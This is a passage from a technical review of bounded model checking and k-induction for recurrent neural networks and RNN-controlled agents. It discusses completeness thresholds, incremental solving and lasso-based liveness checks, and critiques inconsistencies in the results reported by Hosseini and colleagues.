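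The fresh inputs cause a further problem because they can take infinitely many values, whereas a circuit receives one of finitely many combinations of bits at each step. Suppose the recurrent weight in the running example is 0, so that h_t = ReLU(x_t). The network can then reach every possible state, from 0 to 3, in one step, but a run with inputs 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never repeats a state. The length of the longest run without a repeated state, which a SAT solver can check for circuits, is therefore infinite here, although the depth needed is 1.

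Some sufficient depth exists for every network and property. If a violation exists, the length of the shortest one is enough, and if none exists, any depth is. But Bollig's undecidability result for ReLU networks that read a finite alphabet rules out a general method for finding a sufficient depth. If an algorithm could compute one for each such network, trying all sequences up to that length would solve the undecidable problem.

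An RNN on a real computer has finitely many states because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. With 32 hidden values of 32 bits each, the limit is 2^1024 states, which is too large to be useful in practice.

### Induction on the copies

BMC users can also turn bounded queries into an unbounded proof with k-induction. A solver first checks that the property holds in the first k states, then that whenever it holds in k consecutive states, starting from any state, it also holds in the next. Both checks use an ordinary unrolling. In the halved-weight example, k = 1 is enough to prove that the state always stays below 6, because h < 6 implies h/2 + 3 < 6. The proof works even though the set of reachable states never stops growing.

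Induction over more steps can use facts that a single step misses. In the closed-loop version of the running example, the environment returns 3 − h as the next input x, and the property to prove is that h never exceeds 3. With k = 1 the proof fails because the solver may start from h = 3 and x = 3, a combination the system never reaches, which makes the next h equal to 6. With k = 2, the middle state already results from a transition, so its x must equal 3 − h, the next h is exactly 3, and the induction succeeds.

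The invariants of Jacoby and colleagues use one-step induction with a claim that depends on the time t. Their undecided queries show the usual difficulty, which is finding a claim strong enough that its truth at one step implies its truth at the next. For finite circuits, the survey describes a refinement that considers only runs without repeated states, which guarantees that some k settles the property. This guarantee fails for RNNs with real-valued states, again because their runs can continue forever without repeating a state.

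In hardware verification, a neural network can also represent the invariant to be checked. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* trains a network on sample transitions of a circuit to separate states inside the invariant from those outside, and to rank the states inside it. A single-step BMC query then checks the trained network over the whole state space. If the check passes, the property holds for runs of any length.

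### Carrying work over to the next horizon

Raising k one step at a time repeats a lot of work, because the formula for k + 1 contains all the transitions of the formula for k. SAT solvers can avoid some of this repetition. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. For example, if setting p to true and q to false leads to a contradiction, the solver adds the clause "not p or q".

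When k grows, clauses that follow from the initial states and the transitions remain true, but clauses that depend on the list of possible violations may not, because that list changes. The 2003 survey describes a solver that keeps a single formula, removing the clauses that no longer apply and adding those for the new step. It also cites work by Strichman, one of its authors, on tuning SAT solvers to the regular structure of BMC formulas.

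In the recursive encoding, the MILP for each horizon likewise contains the MILP for the previous one, so bounds proved at one horizon stay valid at the next. Suppose a verifier has proved h_5 ≤ 15 in the running example and must next check whether h_6 can reach 19. That would require h_5 ≥ 16, so the solver can rule it out in one deduction. Without the saved bound, the solver has to trace the violation back through all six steps.

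Less of the search can be reused at a longer horizon. Branch and bound usually discards a case because the last output cannot violate the property there, but a later output still might. MILP solvers also generally begin a new search tree when a model gains variables and constraints, although they can try the old solution as a starting point. NeuralSAT, however, learns clauses about which ReLUs are active, and those that follow from the network and the input limits alone would remain valid.

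The RNN timing studies described earlier do not report reusing learned facts between horizons, and it is unclear how much time this would save. When solver time nearly doubles with each step, as it did for the lunar lander with the recursive encoding, all the shorter horizons together take about as long as the last one. Skipping them entirely would save only about half of the total time, so any larger saving would have to come from making the last query easier to solve.

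### Repeating paths and recurrent agents

Some properties have no finite counterexample. If an agent must eventually reach a goal, a run that has not reached it after k steps might still do so later. The 1999 paper handles this by looking for a lasso, which is a run whose last state leads back to an earlier one. Such a run can repeat the loop forever, so a finite formula describes an infinite counterexample.

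The paper's example is a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts, but a design error feeds in a 1 each time instead of a 0. The formula contains two transitions between three states, with the conditions that the register is not empty in any of them and that the last state leads back to one of the three. One solution has the register at 111 in every state, since shifting a 1 into 111 gives 111 again.

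Hosseini and colleagues applied this search to recurrent agents. The repeated state must include both the environment and the agent's hidden state, because an agent that returns to the same position with a different hidden state may act differently. In the closed-loop running example, every run reaches h = 3 and x = 0 after two steps and then stays there. This repetition proves that x never rises above 3, however long the system runs.

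They use three methods, which can settle different kinds of property. Each entry below means that the method can succeed in some cases and returns "unknown" in the others.

| Method | Always C | Eventually C | C1 until C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded paths | Refute | Prove | Prove or refute |
| Repeating path | – | Refute | Refute |
| Invariant | Prove | Refute | Refute |

Checking bounded paths can prove "eventually C" when every run reaches C within k steps. In a finite system, searching in parallel for such a k and for a repeating counterexample always gives an answer, according to the 2003 survey. With real numbers, both searches can go on forever. For example, a state that starts at 1 and halves at every step never reaches 0 and never repeats.

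The repeating-path algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues print is flawed. It computes the set of states that runs can occupy at each step without having reached the goal, and reports a lasso if the sets for two steps overlap, but the overlap can come from two different runs. Suppose a state starts anywhere between 0 and 1, rises by 1 at every step, and has to reach 10. The sets for steps 0 and 1 both contain 1, so the algorithm would report the property as false, although every run reaches the goal within ten steps.

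The original BMC formula avoids this error because its variables describe a single run. A MILP can do the same by requiring the variables of two steps in one chain to be equal. The recursive encoding already contains those variables, so the tool may well work this way. Hosseini and colleagues note that the search needs the exact MILP, since the wider sets from bound propagation could overlap without a real repetition.

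They tested the method on an agent that has to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The agent observes the position of the free end and applies a torque between −2 and 2. The property is that the free end eventually comes within ε of its highest point, at height 1. The search went up to 20 steps, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The table shows the solving time in seconds and the depth at which the search ended.

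| Recurrent units | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 (depth 15) | 32 (13) | 86 (19) | 183 (20) |
| 20 | 2,156 (19) | 6,903 (20) | 5,314 (20) | 6,012 (20) |
| Two layers of 10 | 8,626 (18) | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |

A search that ends before depth 20 within the time limit has either proved or refuted the property, while one that ends at depth 20 may have reached the step limit without doing either. Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 cases. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the 10-unit agent performs worst, but it was also by far the easiest to analyse. For ε = 0.15, doubling the units to 20 raised the time from about a minute to more than half an hour, and arranging those 20 units in two layers quadrupled it.

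The depths in the top row are hard to reconcile. A run that never comes within 0.10 of the top never comes within 0.05 either, so if the search refuted the property for 0.10 at depth 13, it should have refuted it for 0.05 by the same depth, but it continued to 19. If it instead proved the property for 0.10 at depth 13, it should have proved the easier property for 0.15 by then, but it continued to 15. At least one of these depths must be wrong, unless the tool did not stop at the first depth that gave an answer.

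A refutation by lasso also depends heavily on the model of the environment. Like the earlier pendulum study, this one replaces the sine and cosine with linear pieces. A proof that every run reaches the goal within k steps can still hold despite a small error in the model if it has some margin. A lasso requires the state to repeat exactly, so even a small error can invalidate it. In the real pendulum, the state might drift slightly on each round and eventually reach the goal.

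Invariants can prove that a property holds forever. One way to find an invariant is to collect the reachable states step by step until a new step adds nothing, which amounts to finding a completeness threshold for that system. Hosseini and colleagues tried this approach on an agent that balances a pole on a cart and must always keep the pole's angle below a limit. For an agent with two layers of 16 units, they proved the property for all four limits in less than 12 seconds each, after one or two steps of the search. An agent with a single layer of 16 units failed for every limit, which the tool showed in under three seconds.

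The results for a single layer of 32 units contain another contradiction. The tool proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds, but timed out on the looser limits of π/30 and π/10. A pole that always stays within π/40 also stays within the looser limits, so the proof for π/40 should have settled all three.
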